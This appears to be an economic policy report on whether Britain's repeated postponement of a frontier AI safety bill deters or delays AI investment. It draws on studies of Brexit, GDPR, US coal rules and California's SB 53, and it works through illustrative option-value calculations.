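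Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2022, final version 2025), in *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*, estimated how likely power companies thought it was that a later rule on toxic emissions would be enforced. They inferred this from the companies' decisions about installing equipment or closing plants, using a model of competition between them, rather than by asking the companies. The estimated chance of enforcement fell as low as 43%. Settling the matter early would have raised the companies' profits by $1.39 billion, but it would also have raised the cost of pollution by between $0.65 billion and $1.78 billion. If plants had been unlikely to close, early certainty would have reduced pollution instead. These estimates depend on the model, but they put a large cost on doubt about a single rule and show that early certainty can benefit the regulated companies without benefiting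 the public.

### Removing a tariff threat

In the coal and wind cases, the uncertainty was about rules that would change what companies paid or earned. The economists Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão study something closer to a pure threat. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, American tariffs on most of its goods stayed the same, but Congress gave up its yearly chance to raise them. According to Baker and colleagues, Handley and Limão find that uncertainty about trade policy delays companies' entry into a market. In *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern across research on trade reforms, where making a temporary agreement permanent usually brings extra investment and jobs.

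This is a useful comparison for a promised bill, because AI developers in Britain face no testing duty today but may face one later. But the threatened tariff could only be higher than the current one, so removing the threat lowers the average tariff exporters expect as well as their uncertainty, and even here the two effects occur together. The trade agreements also ended the threat by locking in the lower tariff. The British equivalent would be a lasting promise not to impose a testing duty, but no government can bind its successors to such a promise. A law with a firm upper limit on what the duty could require would come closest, since Parliament would at least have to change it in public.

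### Brexit

The closest British precedent for a policy left unresolved for years is the country's departure from the European Union. Voters chose to leave in June 2016. Parliament repeatedly rejected the withdrawal agreement in early 2019, the deadline for leaving moved, and the two sides agreed a trade deal a week before it took effect at the start of 2021. Bloom and colleagues started a survey, the Decision Maker Panel, in 2016 to follow the effects on companies. More than 2,000 companies answer it each month, usually through their finance chief.

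Soon after the vote, just under 40% of companies ranked Brexit among their three largest sources of uncertainty. The share reached about 55% in early 2019, as the original deadline approached, and did not fall consistently below 40% until spring 2021. In September 2025 it was still 16%.

To estimate the effect on investment, Bloom and colleagues scored about 7,000 companies from 0 to 1 on how much they had depended on the EU before the Brexit vote. The score averages their EU exports, imports, workers, directors and ownership, and the share of their sales covered by EU regulations. Most of the country had not expected the result, so a gap that opened between high and low scorers after 2016 is probably due to Brexit. Investment by a company with the average score of 0.1 grew 1.7 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have with a score of zero. Over seven years, that left business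 investment about 12% lower. Adjusting for how hard the pandemic hit each company made very little difference to the estimate.

Bloom and colleagues also compared Britain with 33 similar countries. In November 2025 they used this comparison to estimate an 18% loss of investment, with a range of 13% to 26% depending on how they weighted the countries. Their revised paper put the loss at 12% to 13% by the end of 2025. Because the country comparison had produced the higher of the earlier figures, it seems to be the estimate that changed, and the company survey looks like the more stable estimate.

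The 12% to 13% estimate includes all of Brexit's effects, not just uncertainty. Companies expected Brexit to lower their sales by about 2.5% in the long run, and they also reported higher costs. Bloom and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of uncertainty by including companies' expected change in sales and their uncertainty ratings in the same calculation. Uncertainty explained most of the fall in investment, while lower expected sales mattered more for the fall in employment. This fits the theory, because a company can cut staff more easily than it can recover the price of a factory.

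The split between uncertainty and expected lost sales is much less secure than the total. Companies that feared for their sales also tended to report uncertainty, so the two effects are hard to separate statistically. A company that did badly for other reasons may also have blamed Brexit in the survey. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge both problems and put most weight on the estimate based on pre-referendum dependence on the EU, which cannot tell the two causes apart. Uncertainty probably did a good part of the damage, but nobody can attribute a precise share of the 12% to delay.

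Preparing for Brexit also took up executives' time, which models of waiting leave out. Between 2017 and 2020, about three-quarters of finance chiefs spent at least some time on it, and nearly 10% spent six hours or more a week. Companies whose finance chiefs spent longer had weaker productivity growth before Britain left, although that does not prove the preparation caused it.

### Lost or only postponed

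A country loses a little time if companies only delay investing until they know the rules, but it loses the investment if they never come back. The evidence varies from case to case, and how long the uncertainty lasts and on what terms it ends both seem to matter.

Companies make most of their postponed investment after a short wait. Tulane University's *The cost of political uncertainty* (2016) reports Candace Jens's finding that American companies cut investment by an average of 5% before elections for state governor and made up most, but not all, of the cut afterwards. If they made up four-fifths of it (a hypothetical share), the lasting loss would be 1% of a year's investment. The Florida and Texas coal plants also caught up, at least in part, in the years after the ruling. Stokey's model predicts this kind of burst in investment.

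The effect of Brexit on investment built up gradually, with no such burst, and was still there at the end of 2025, when the trade deal was five years old. A gap in growth of 1.7 percentage points a year leaves investment 1.7% lower than it would otherwise have been in the first year, 3.4% lower in the second and 11.9% lower in the seventh. Over the seven years, the shortfalls add up to almost half of one year's investment. In 2016 forecasters expected Brexit to reduce British output by about 4% in the long run. That forecast was roughly right after five years but too low after ten, and Bloom and colleagues think the drawn-out process may be part of the reason.

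Britain lost some of this investment because it ended up with worse access to its largest market, which made some projects unprofitable. The loss therefore does not show that long uncertainty destroys investment by itself. But some of what companies cut would be hard to make up later, whatever the trading terms. They reported spending less on research, software and training as well as on buildings and machinery. Those that had depended more on the EU also became somewhat less likely to apply for patents, although the evidence on patents is tentative.

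When a company postpones an investment, the country may lose it permanently. An American developer that needs computing power in 2026 but is unsure about British rules can rent from a site in Norway, and it will not need the same capacity again when those rules are clear. Growing demand might bring a later project to Britain, but Britain would still have missed the first. Julio and Yook's finding on foreign affiliates makes this more worrying for a mid-sized state than the domestic election figures do. It also weakens ministers' case for delay if the delay itself prolongs investors' uncertainty, a question covered in "Whether postponement shortens or prolongs uncertainty".

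### Whether the results carry over to AI

AI companies have spent heavily on data centres while governments were still arguing about the rules. That is compatible with the findings above, because the economists estimated how much less companies invest than they otherwise would have, and an industry can fall below that level while spending far more than it did last year. The boom does show that any reduction in investment from regulatory uncertainty has been small compared with the effect of demand. This fits the earlier calculation, in which uncertainty about regulation barely added to a data centre's total volatility.

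The size of these effects is hard to apply to the British bill, because Brexit put trade, migration and regulation in doubt for a large part of the economy, while the bill would have bound a handful of companies. For a rough idea, suppose a frontier developer earns 5% of its revenue in Britain (an invented figure) and that doubt about a testing duty threatens those sales as much as American budget disputes threaten sales to the federal government. By Baker and colleagues' estimate, a doubling of uncertainty would lower the developer's quarterly investment rate by 0.11 percentage points, against a typical rate of 4.2%. That would cut its investment by less than 3%, and even this is far too high an estimate, because a testing duty alone would put few sales at risk.

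The kind of investment matters too. Fabrizio's wind farms and Dorsey's scrubbers existed because of a rule, so doubt about the rule naturally held them back. Data centres do not depend on safety law. The nearest match to a scrubber is what a developer would spend to meet a testing duty, such as staff to run evaluations or secure ways for AISI to examine a model. While the duty remains in doubt, a developer has good reason to prefer arrangements it can end, and its voluntary agreement with AISI is one of them, much as low-sulphur coal was for the plants in Texas. On this reading the coal evidence says less about whether Britain will get data centres than about whether developers will prepare for a law before it exists. ("What delay costs safety oversight" considers the consequences.)

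None of these economists measured uncertainty about AI rules. Baker and colleagues' method could be adapted by adding AI terms to the search, but the resulting count would be hard to interpret in Britain. Articles about AI mention uncertainty in connection with jobs, share prices and much else, so the count might rise with no change in what investors thought about the law. It might also fall if newspapers stopped covering the bill after 2025, which could mean that investors no longer expected one or only that journalists had turned to other stories.

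Comparing investments directly would be better, for example by tracking data centres meant for frontier developers and those meant for ordinary business customers before and after each postponement. But Dorsey studied 1,161 boilers and Bloom and colleagues studied 7,000 companies, while Britain has only a few data centres of this kind, each with its own terms on power, planning and tax. One large project that failed over its grid connection could hide any effect of the law.

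A survey might be more useful. The Decision Maker Panel adds questions on current issues, and it could ask about frontier safety rules in the words it used for Brexit, when companies answered on a scale from "not important" to the largest current source of uncertainty. But it samples businesses registered in Britain, and decisions about the investment that ministers fear losing are mostly made in American head offices. Someone would have to ask the question there, and also ask whether the company would prefer a testing duty with fixed terms or several more years without knowing the rules.

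## Whether safety rules themselves reduce AI investment

A rule can put investors off even when they know exactly what it requires and how long it will last. The size of this effect depends on whom the law binds and how much it costs them.

### Whom a frontier law would bind

There is no British draft, so American state laws are the best guide to what a narrow frontier law looks like. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, introduced the first enforceable American rules for the most advanced models, according to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?*. The law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

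These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. They must also report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. A smaller company that trains such a model has to report incidents too, but it can release the model with a short notice giving little more than the release date, languages and intended uses.

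After amendments, New York's RAISE Act has the same thresholds, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither law is aimed at small developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host or license other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers. A company that builds a data centre and rents it to OpenAI therefore has no duties under the law, and neither does a start-up that sells a legal assistant running on OpenAI's model. If the start-up adapts another developer's model, the Californian definition counts the computing power the start-up itself has used, which will normally be far below the threshold.

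Legislators do not have to exempt data centres. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The governor vetoed it in 2024. The European Union's rules cover more developers than the American states' rules because the EU has a lower threshold and can also designate smaller models that it considers dangerous. If a British minister wanted to keep data centre investors out of the law, a definition like the one in California's current law would be enough.

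Investors in start-ups and data centres could still suffer indirectly. A start-up that runs on an American model would lose its product if the developer withdrew from Britain (see "Access to foreign AI models"). But the cost of compliance would fall on very few companies. When the US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule for advanced models and large computing clusters, it expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies.

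### What compliance would cost

The department estimated that those companies would need 5,000 hours a year in total. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?* puts this at 333 hours each if there are 15 companies. Three business groups objected that the estimate was much too low, and a payments industry executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company.

AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, a commentary from a think tank critical of the RAISE Act, gives a higher number of hours. It reports that leading chatbots, after reading the act, estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours for each developer in the first year, or about one full-time employee. Chatbots' guesses are poor evidence, but these are useful mainly because even the figures a critic of the law chose to publish are small.

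At $101 an hour, the rate for lawyers in a Californian government assessment, 2,810 hours would cost about $283,000. At $395 an hour, a market rate for contract software engineers, they would cost $1.1 million. SB 53 counts a company as large if its revenue exceeds $500 million, so even the higher figure is at most about 0.2% of a large company's revenue. Training a frontier model cost more than $100 million in 2024, and *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost was growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. That year Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted costs of about $1 billion for the models then in training and around $10 billion for the next generation, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

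Fines would have little effect on AI investment. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists a maximum fine of $1 million per violation in California. New York can fine companies up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators cut these limits from $10 million and $30 million.

These laws mostly require paperwork, though, while the British plan for testing by AISI would also require a developer to provide secure access, answer questions and perhaps fix what the testers found. If this took 20 full-time engineers at $395 an hour, which is probably a high estimate, it would cost $15.8 million a year, or 1.6% of a $1 billion training run. Estimates based on hours also leave out the revenue a developer loses if testing delays a release.

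*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses an even more demanding duty, under which developers would have to present a structured argument, with evidence, that their system is safe. The companies concerned are rich enough to bear the cost, which is one argument for the duty, but a company deciding whether to sell in Britain will compare the cost of British rules with its British profits, not its global wealth. If developers earn 5% of their revenue in Britain (the invented share from the previous section), one with $20 billion in total revenue earns $1 billion there and could easily absorb a $15.8 million bill, while one with $500 million earns $25 million there and might well leave.

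The rules therefore have a negligible effect on how much the largest developers invest, but the effect could be serious for the smallest developers the law covers. Raising the revenue threshold, using a test that varies with the size of the British business, or accepting tests the company has already done elsewhere would each solve most of this problem.

### Venture investment after Europe's data protection law

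Rules may deter investors for reasons other than compliance costs. Investors might take a new law as a sign that a country is hostile to technology, or find it too much trouble to learn how the law works. The evidence people cite most often for this concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how companies handle personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of global revenue.

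The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals, in which investors buy stakes in young companies, in the EU and the United States before and after the law. The method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that European deals would otherwise have followed the American trend. In their first version, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, had only about four months of data from after enforcement began. They found 17.6% fewer deals a week and 39.6% less money in the average deal. (Britain was still an EU member, and they counted it among the affected countries.)

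The published version used data from January 2014 to April 2019. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports 26.1% fewer deals a month in the EU than the American trend implied. The effect was larger in the first six months than in the next six. It was also larger among start-ups that depended on data (31%), start-ups up to three years old (30.3%) and early-stage deals (34%).

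The 26% shortfall measures European deals relative to American ones, so it does not mean that a quarter of European deals disappeared. If European deals had fallen from 100 to 90 while American ones rose from 100 to 120, the shortfall would be 25%, although Europe had lost only ten deals. An American boom unrelated to the law would therefore make the law's effect look larger than it was. To check for this, the economists also compared the EU with the rest of the world outside the United States and found a similar result.

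Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% relative to deals in the United States. Deals by EU investors fell by 13%, but this was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by European investors, presumably because the Europeans knew the rules better.

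A later revision, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), added a third comparison, between industries that use a lot of personal data and those that use little. Suppose American-backed deals fell by 30% in Europe's data-heavy industries and by 10% in its other industries. Something other than the law, such as a weak European economy, may have hurt both groups, so the method counts only the difference between the two declines as an effect of the law. This stricter test still found a relative decline of 19.2%, but only for deals with American investors and no European ones.

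| Version | What it compares | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 working paper | EU and US start-ups, July 2017 to September 2018 | 17.6% in weekly deals |
| 2021 article | EU and US start-ups, 2014 to April 2019 | 26.1% in monthly deals |
| June 2025 follow-up | EU and US start-ups, by location of investor, 2014 to 2019 | 20.6% in monthly deals led by US investors |
| Revised follow-up | The same, and also data-heavy industries against others | 19.2% in deals with US but no EU investors |

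The estimates measure slightly different things, so their similar size is weaker evidence than it appears. But they all show a decline, so it seems safe to conclude that the GDPR reduced foreign investment in young European technology companies for at least a year or so.

The amount of money Europe lost is less clear. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) puts the fall in American investment at about $1.6 billion a year and reports that it eased over time. Commentators have gone beyond these findings. ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) reports the fall in the number of deals as a fall in investment, says it has lasted since the law was introduced, and mentions it alongside a gap of $1.21 trillion between American and European venture capital from 2015 to 2024. That gap averages $121 billion a year, and the lost American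 investment would explain about 1.3% of it. Any money that European investors withheld would add to this share.

### Few companies and nearly every company

The GDPR applies to almost every business that handles Europeans' personal data, including a three-person start-up with a mailing list. The fall in investment was largest among the newest companies, which have no compliance department and little money to set one up. A frontier AI law exempts almost all of these companies. If the GDPR drove investors away by burdening small companies, a frontier law should drive away far fewer.

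The GDPR was also much vaguer than a testing duty needs to be. Start-ups did not know which kinds of consent would satisfy regulators, enforcement could vary between member states, and the big platforms many start-ups relied on announced their own plans only around the time enforcement began. Jia and colleagues list this uncertainty, along with the cost of compliance, among the likely reasons for the fall. Their figures therefore combine the level effect with the uncertainty discussed in the previous two sections, and nobody has separated them. Deals for consumer-facing start-ups fell between the law's adoption and its enforcement, when no company yet had to comply but investors could already foresee the cost.

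The result should still worry British ministers, because foreign investors reacted most. In an earlier analysis of investors' locations, Jia, Jin and Wagman found that after the GDPR, deals fell by 22.2% among foreign investors, 15.8% among investors from other EU countries and 12.1% among domestic ones. They suggest that distant investors know less about local enforcement and have better alternatives at home. Britain particularly wants American money, so it depends on the group that reacted most. But an American investor considering a London start-up would not need to do the kind of extra research that the GDPR demanded, because the testing duty would not apply to the start-up.

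Jia and colleagues warn against applying their results to other laws, even California's privacy law, which lets companies collect data unless the customer objects. They also describe something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country may attract investment with laxer rules than its neighbours, even though all would be better off with strict ones. This is a better argument for the international agreement Burnham prefers than for having no rules, and it applies only if the rules drive investors away.

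Regulation can also attract some investment. According to IAPP's *Academic report*, investment in European start-ups working on privacy and security rose by 50% after the GDPR. These start-ups sell products and services that other companies need to comply with the law, but there were too few of them to make up for the general fall in investment.

### After California's law

SB 53 is closer to what Britain considered, and it applies to the companies Britain would most want to regulate. California's frontier developers did not leave. Moving to Texas would not have freed them from such duties if they wanted to keep selling in New York, whose law covers developers that make their models available in the state. The Illinois legislature also approved a stricter law, SB 315, in 2026.

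It is too early to say much more. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and a company's spending this year mostly reflects contracts it signed earlier. No study seems to have measured how share prices reacted to the law, and such a study would be hard to do. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies when the governor signed it, so they had no publicly traded shares. Google and Meta were publicly traded, but a few hundred hours of paperwork could not visibly change the value of companies that size.

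The law also required little that was new. According to its preamble, the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks. The most contentious proposal, and the closest to the British plan, was mandatory outside evaluation. CSIS reports that legislators dropped it from both the California and New York laws, in New York after fierce opposition. Illinois kept it in SB 315, so Illinois will be a much better test for Britain than California.

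Developers accepted disclosure but resisted outside testing, which suggests that they expect testing to burden them more, perhaps by reducing their control over release dates. However, lobbying is weak evidence about where a company will invest.

### After the European rules

On 2 August 2025 the EU's AI Act began to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models. All of them have to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out. (The EU has postponed separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, which "Whether postponement shortens or prolongs uncertainty" discusses.)

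Share prices move as soon as news arrives, so they offer a quick test of what investors think a rule will cost. An event study measures how far a company's shares move around an announcement, beyond what the rest of the market would predict. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an IMF working paper, applies this method to the Commission's first proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. Shares of companies that had a large presence in the EU and were quickly hiring AI staff did better than others. The paper's explanation is that these companies had an advantage over competitors because they already knew how to deal with European regulators.

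This comparison shows which companies investors expected to cope best, but the Act could still have reduced the value of all of them. The 2021 proposal also came before ChatGPT, and the EU added rules for general-purpose models only later, so investors could not have been reacting to the duties relevant here.

*Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck, 2026) examines 526 announcements about AI by large European companies between 2015 and 2024. Shares fell by an average of 0.176% over three days, and the reaction was not significantly different when the announcement mentioned rules such as the AI Act. This is weak evidence against the idea that mentioning regulation scares investors. However, most of these companies use AI rather than develop frontier models, and the data end before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began.

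Slobodan Tomić and Ognjen Dragičević looked for a longer-term effect in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (2026), which analysed 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office from before and after the GDPR, the European Green Deal and the AI Act. Patenting did not fall in absolute terms after any of them, and in AI the EU did better than the United States. They also estimated that strict regulation explains only about 2% of the gap between the EU and the United States in research spending as a share of the economy. They attributed the rest to factors such as shallower capital markets and a different mix of industries.

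The patent evidence is good against the sweeping claim that EU regulation kills innovation, but it is less informative about frontier rules. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, so a dataset released in February 2026 contains almost nothing filed after the general-purpose duties took effect. Patents also don't measure investment in data centres. The EU subsidised chips and AI while it was writing the Act, and Tomić and Dragičević themselves think the combination of subsidies and regulation is what worked. The GDPR had no such subsidy programme, and after it, patents in privacy technology fell relative to other places, although the number of high-quality ones rose.

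Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, points out that Chinese AI companies took off after Beijing regulated AI. Since 2023 China has required companies to register public chatbots and have them assessed before release, which is a heavier condition than anything in SB 53. China's experience shows that an AI industry can grow under compulsory checks before release.

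China's example is little comfort to Britain, because it shows that a country's own companies will comply with its rules, and Britain is mainly worried about foreign companies. Chinese developers have a home market of more than a billion people, and the government keeps the main American rivals out of it, so they would have had every reason to accept the rules. An American developer that finds British rules annoying can do without the British market much more easily.

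### Five mid-sized states

Mid-sized states should in principle be a closer comparison for Britain. South Korea and Japan have passed AI laws, while Canada, Australia and Britain proposed binding rules of some kind but did not enact them.

| Country | What the government did | Burden on frontier developers | Full calendar years since the law took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024; in force from January 2026 | Safety duties for the largest models; fines of at most 30 million won (about $20,000), with a grace period of at least a year | None |
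| Japan | Passed an AI promotion law in May 2025; fully in force from September 2025 | No penalties | None |
| Canada | Introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022; it lapsed in January 2025 | None | – |
| Australia | Proposed compulsory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024; dropped them in December 2025 | None | – |
| Britain | Promised a frontier bill in 2024; none by December 2026 | None | – |

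Comparing investment before and after these dates cannot yet show whether safety rules reduce it. South Korea's law has been in force for less than a year, and with the fines on hold it has cost companies little so far. Japan's law, which *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists as the Act on Promotion of Research and Development and Utilization of AI-Related Technologies, is mainly meant to encourage the industry. Because Japan has no strict rules, a rise in investment there in 2027 would not show that investors do not mind them.

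The two laws show that governments have options between a strict law and no law. A government that is mainly worried about investors can pass a law with light duties and small fines, so that companies at least know whom the state considers responsible and for what. It is unclear whether such a law would make frontier AI any safer.

A few more years of data would help less than one might expect, because very large deals dominate the totals. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that such deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide. If a country normally attracts £2 billion of AI investment a year, a single additional £3 billion data centre would raise that year's total by 150%. If the company signed the contract a month after a new law, the law would appear to have increased investment. The same paper found that IT infrastructure accounted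 for 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but only 28% within the EU. Most of the higher figure came from one group of investors in one country.

Five countries are also too few for this comparison. If laws had no effect and the countries' investment growth came out in random order, the two with laws would still have the worst growth one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two countries out of five. Economists usually want that probability to be below one in twenty before they take a result seriously, so no ranking of these five countries could meet the normal standard.

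The countries differ in other ways that matter more than their AI laws. South Korea makes a large share of the world's memory chips, and its AI investment would boom in 2026 under almost any law. The EU launched a plan in 2025 to mobilise €200 billion for AI, and a mid-sized state that passes an AI law may well spend public money on AI at the same time, for the same political reasons. Governments also choose when to regulate. A government that already has plenty of investment can risk a strict law, while one that badly needs investment may drop its bill. This would make the laws appear to help investment even if they slightly reduced it.

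The five are also not independent. If an American company put a data centre in Osaka instead of South Korea because it disliked South Korea's law, Japan would gain what South Korea lost, and the investment gap between them would be twice South Korea's loss.

A better comparison would be between companies just above and just below a law's threshold in the same country. South Korea could be a place to try this once the fines apply, but very few companies there are near the threshold.

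### What else investors weigh in Britain

Even if a testing duty added to data centre investors' costs, they would face much larger obstacles. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, write that British industrial electricity costs three times as much as American, and that the government admits some data centre projects face fifteen-year waits for a grid connection. About 80% of the country's working data centre capacity is in London, despite years of plans to spread it around.

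Suppose the £1 billion data centre from the earlier sections draws 30 megawatts all year, and an American site pays £60 per megawatt hour. These figures are invented, and only the price ratio between the two countries comes from Cavanaugh and Singer. At three times the American price, the British site would pay £31.5 million a year more for power than an identical one in the United States. At a 10% discount rate, that reduces its value by £315 million, compared with £100 million for the £10 million testing bill in the earlier example.

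A delay in connecting to the grid can be worse still. If a company has to wait fifteen years to build a project worth £15 million more than it costs, that gain is worth only £3.6 million today. Most companies would build somewhere else, whatever Parliament decided about testing.

On 9 April 2026, OpenAI paused its Stargate UK project, citing both regulation and energy costs. It had announced the project in September 2025 with the chip maker Nvidia and the British data centre company Nscale, and planned to install 8,000 AI chips at sites in north-east England and perhaps 31,000 later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment.

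Britain had no frontier safety law in April 2026 and no bill in progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) identifies the regulation blamed for the pause as the rules on AI and copyright. The government had still not settled these rules, which matter far more to a developer than the cost of safety testing. If copyright contributed to the pause, it was mostly because the rules were unsettled, so the case supports the theory that investors wait for decisions at least as well as it supports the theory that rules deter them.

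OpenAI also had reasons unrelated to Britain. According to Bloomberg, it was cutting back ambitious spending plans before its initial public offering. Computer Weekly found no planning application or construction at Cobalt Park, one of the project's sites, so the planning system had not had a chance to delay work there. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, told the magazine that the concerns about copyright and energy were real but that the decision looked more like a calculated pause than a sudden setback.

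A company in that position has good reason to mention things the government can change. Citing high electricity prices and uncertain copyright rules puts pressure on ministers, who might respond with cheaper power or a friendlier law, while admitting that it needs to look thrifty for its new shareholders would gain it nothing. So the stated reasons are probably true, but their order and emphasis should not count for much.

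Some investment comes to Britain for reasons that a safety law would not affect or would even strengthen. Cavanaugh and Singer point to British expertise in AI models for scientific research, which has attracted companies such as Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery firm. They also write that an AI assurance industry, which checks AI systems for other companies, has developed around AISI and employs more than 12,500 people. Much of that industry probably serves ordinary businesses and would exist without AISI. But a law requiring outside testing would bring it customers, as the GDPR did for privacy start-ups, and give Britain a head start in selling the service to countries that legislate later.

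## Whether postponement shortens or prolongs uncertainty

When a government postpones a law, investors may not know whether the rules will ever take effect, what they will require, or when they will start. A delay can reduce one of these uncertainties while increasing another.

Britain no longer has a date for AI legislation. When peers asked about it in November 2025, the minister could not confirm "the timing of any such Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

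Investors also know less about what the rules will contain than they did in 2024, when the plan was to require a handful of developers to give AISI their models. Ministers later considered adding copyright. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that in September 2026 they were also looking at ways to limit who could use AI models that seriously threaten national security. That month Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single independent oversight body. In October Breese found that the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. *Preparing for AI emergencies*, a bulletin from the law firm Burges Salmon, refers to an anticipated bill whose scope, content and consultation date had not been announced.

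The chance of any law has probably fallen since 2024, but not steadily. On 23 September 2026, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to Liam Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Less than eleven weeks later, Reynolds ruled out a testing duty.

### Moving the decision further away

The project in "Why uncertain rules make investors wait" costs £100 million and will be worth £140 million under light rules or £90 million under strict ones, which are equally likely. Building now brings an average gain of £15 million, while waiting a year to learn which rules apply is worth £18.2 million. If the government says it will decide in two years instead of one, the company can still avoid building under strict rules, but any gain under light rules comes a year later, so waiting is worth only £16.5 million.

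| Years until the company learns the rules | Value of waiting | Value of building now | Value of building now, counting earnings before the rules start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £18.2m | £15.0m | £17.3m |
| 2 | £16.5m | £15.0m | £19.3m |
| 3 | £15.0m | £15.0m | £21.2m |
| 4 | £13.7m | £15.0m | £22.9m |

In the simple version, shown in the middle two columns, building now and waiting are about equally attractive to the company when the decision is three years away, and at four years it builds. A government can therefore get companies to invest sooner by postponing a decision for long enough, without resolving anything. This is probably the best theoretical argument for postponement. But it works only if investors believe that nothing will happen for several years, and for most of the period after 2024 British ministers kept suggesting that a bill was on its way.

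Suppose instead that the decision always appears to be a year away. In 2024 the company expects an answer in 2025, so it waits. In 2025 it expects one in 2026, and waiting again looks better than building, at £18.2 million against £15 million, so it waits again. If the answer finally comes in 2028, waiting will have been worth £13.7 million in 2024 terms, less than the £15 million from building at the start. The company ends up worse off even though its choice each year was reasonable given what it believed.

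Real investors would stop believing the government after a while. Let p be the chance that the decision comes in any given year, and W the value of waiting. A year from now the company either has its answer, which is worth £20 million on average, or is back where it started. So 1.1W = 20p + (1 − p)W, which gives:

W = 20p / (0.1 + p)

Waiting is worth £16.7 million if p is 50%, so the company waits, and £13.3 million if p is 20%, so it builds. The two choices are worth the same when p is 30%. Someone who heard in autumn 2024 that a bill was due by Christmas would have put p far above 30%, while someone who had watched the government miss two or three dates might well have put it lower. On this view, Britain's open-ended delay did most of its harm early on, while people still took the dates seriously.

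### What a delay tells investors about the odds

Investors may also read a postponement as a sign that the government has lost interest. If the company lowers its estimate of the chance of strict rules from 50% to 20%, building now is worth £30 million and waiting a year is worth £29.1 million, so it builds. The anonymous briefings in February 2025 that ministers feared Washington's reaction should have made strict rules seem less likely to anyone who believed them.

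The effect is easy to undo. If the company puts the chance of strict rules at 30%, building now is worth £25 million and waiting is worth £25.5 million, so it goes back to waiting. A speech like Burnham's on 30 November 2026, which warned that AI may be close to improving itself, could plausibly raise an investor's estimate to 30%, and Reynolds's interview six days later could lower it again.

A delay may also make the eventual law harsher. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) told MPs to prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents "act beyond their instructions". If such an incident happened before the law passed, Parliament would probably legislate quickly and more strictly than it would have in 2024. Suppose this possibility lowers the project's value under strict rules from £90 million to £75 million. Building now is then worth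 only £7.5 million on average, while waiting is worth £13.7 million even if the decision is four years away, so the company waits. The argument that a distant date encourages companies to build now therefore holds only if the worst law investors can imagine does not get worse in the meantime.

### Earnings before the rules start

The simple version of the example leaves out the project's income before any rules apply. Suppose it earns £14 million a year under light rules and £9 million under strict ones, which at a 10% discount rate gives the values of £140 million and £90 million. If strict rules start only when the government decides, a company that builds today collects the higher income until then. The last column of the table includes this income. Waiting is still worth more if the decision is a year away, but by less than £1 million, and building is worth more once the decision is more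 than about fifteen months away.

This makes postponement look much better for investment than the simple version does. With a two-year delay, the project would be worth almost £99 million even if the rules turned out strict, so the company would have little reason to regret investing.

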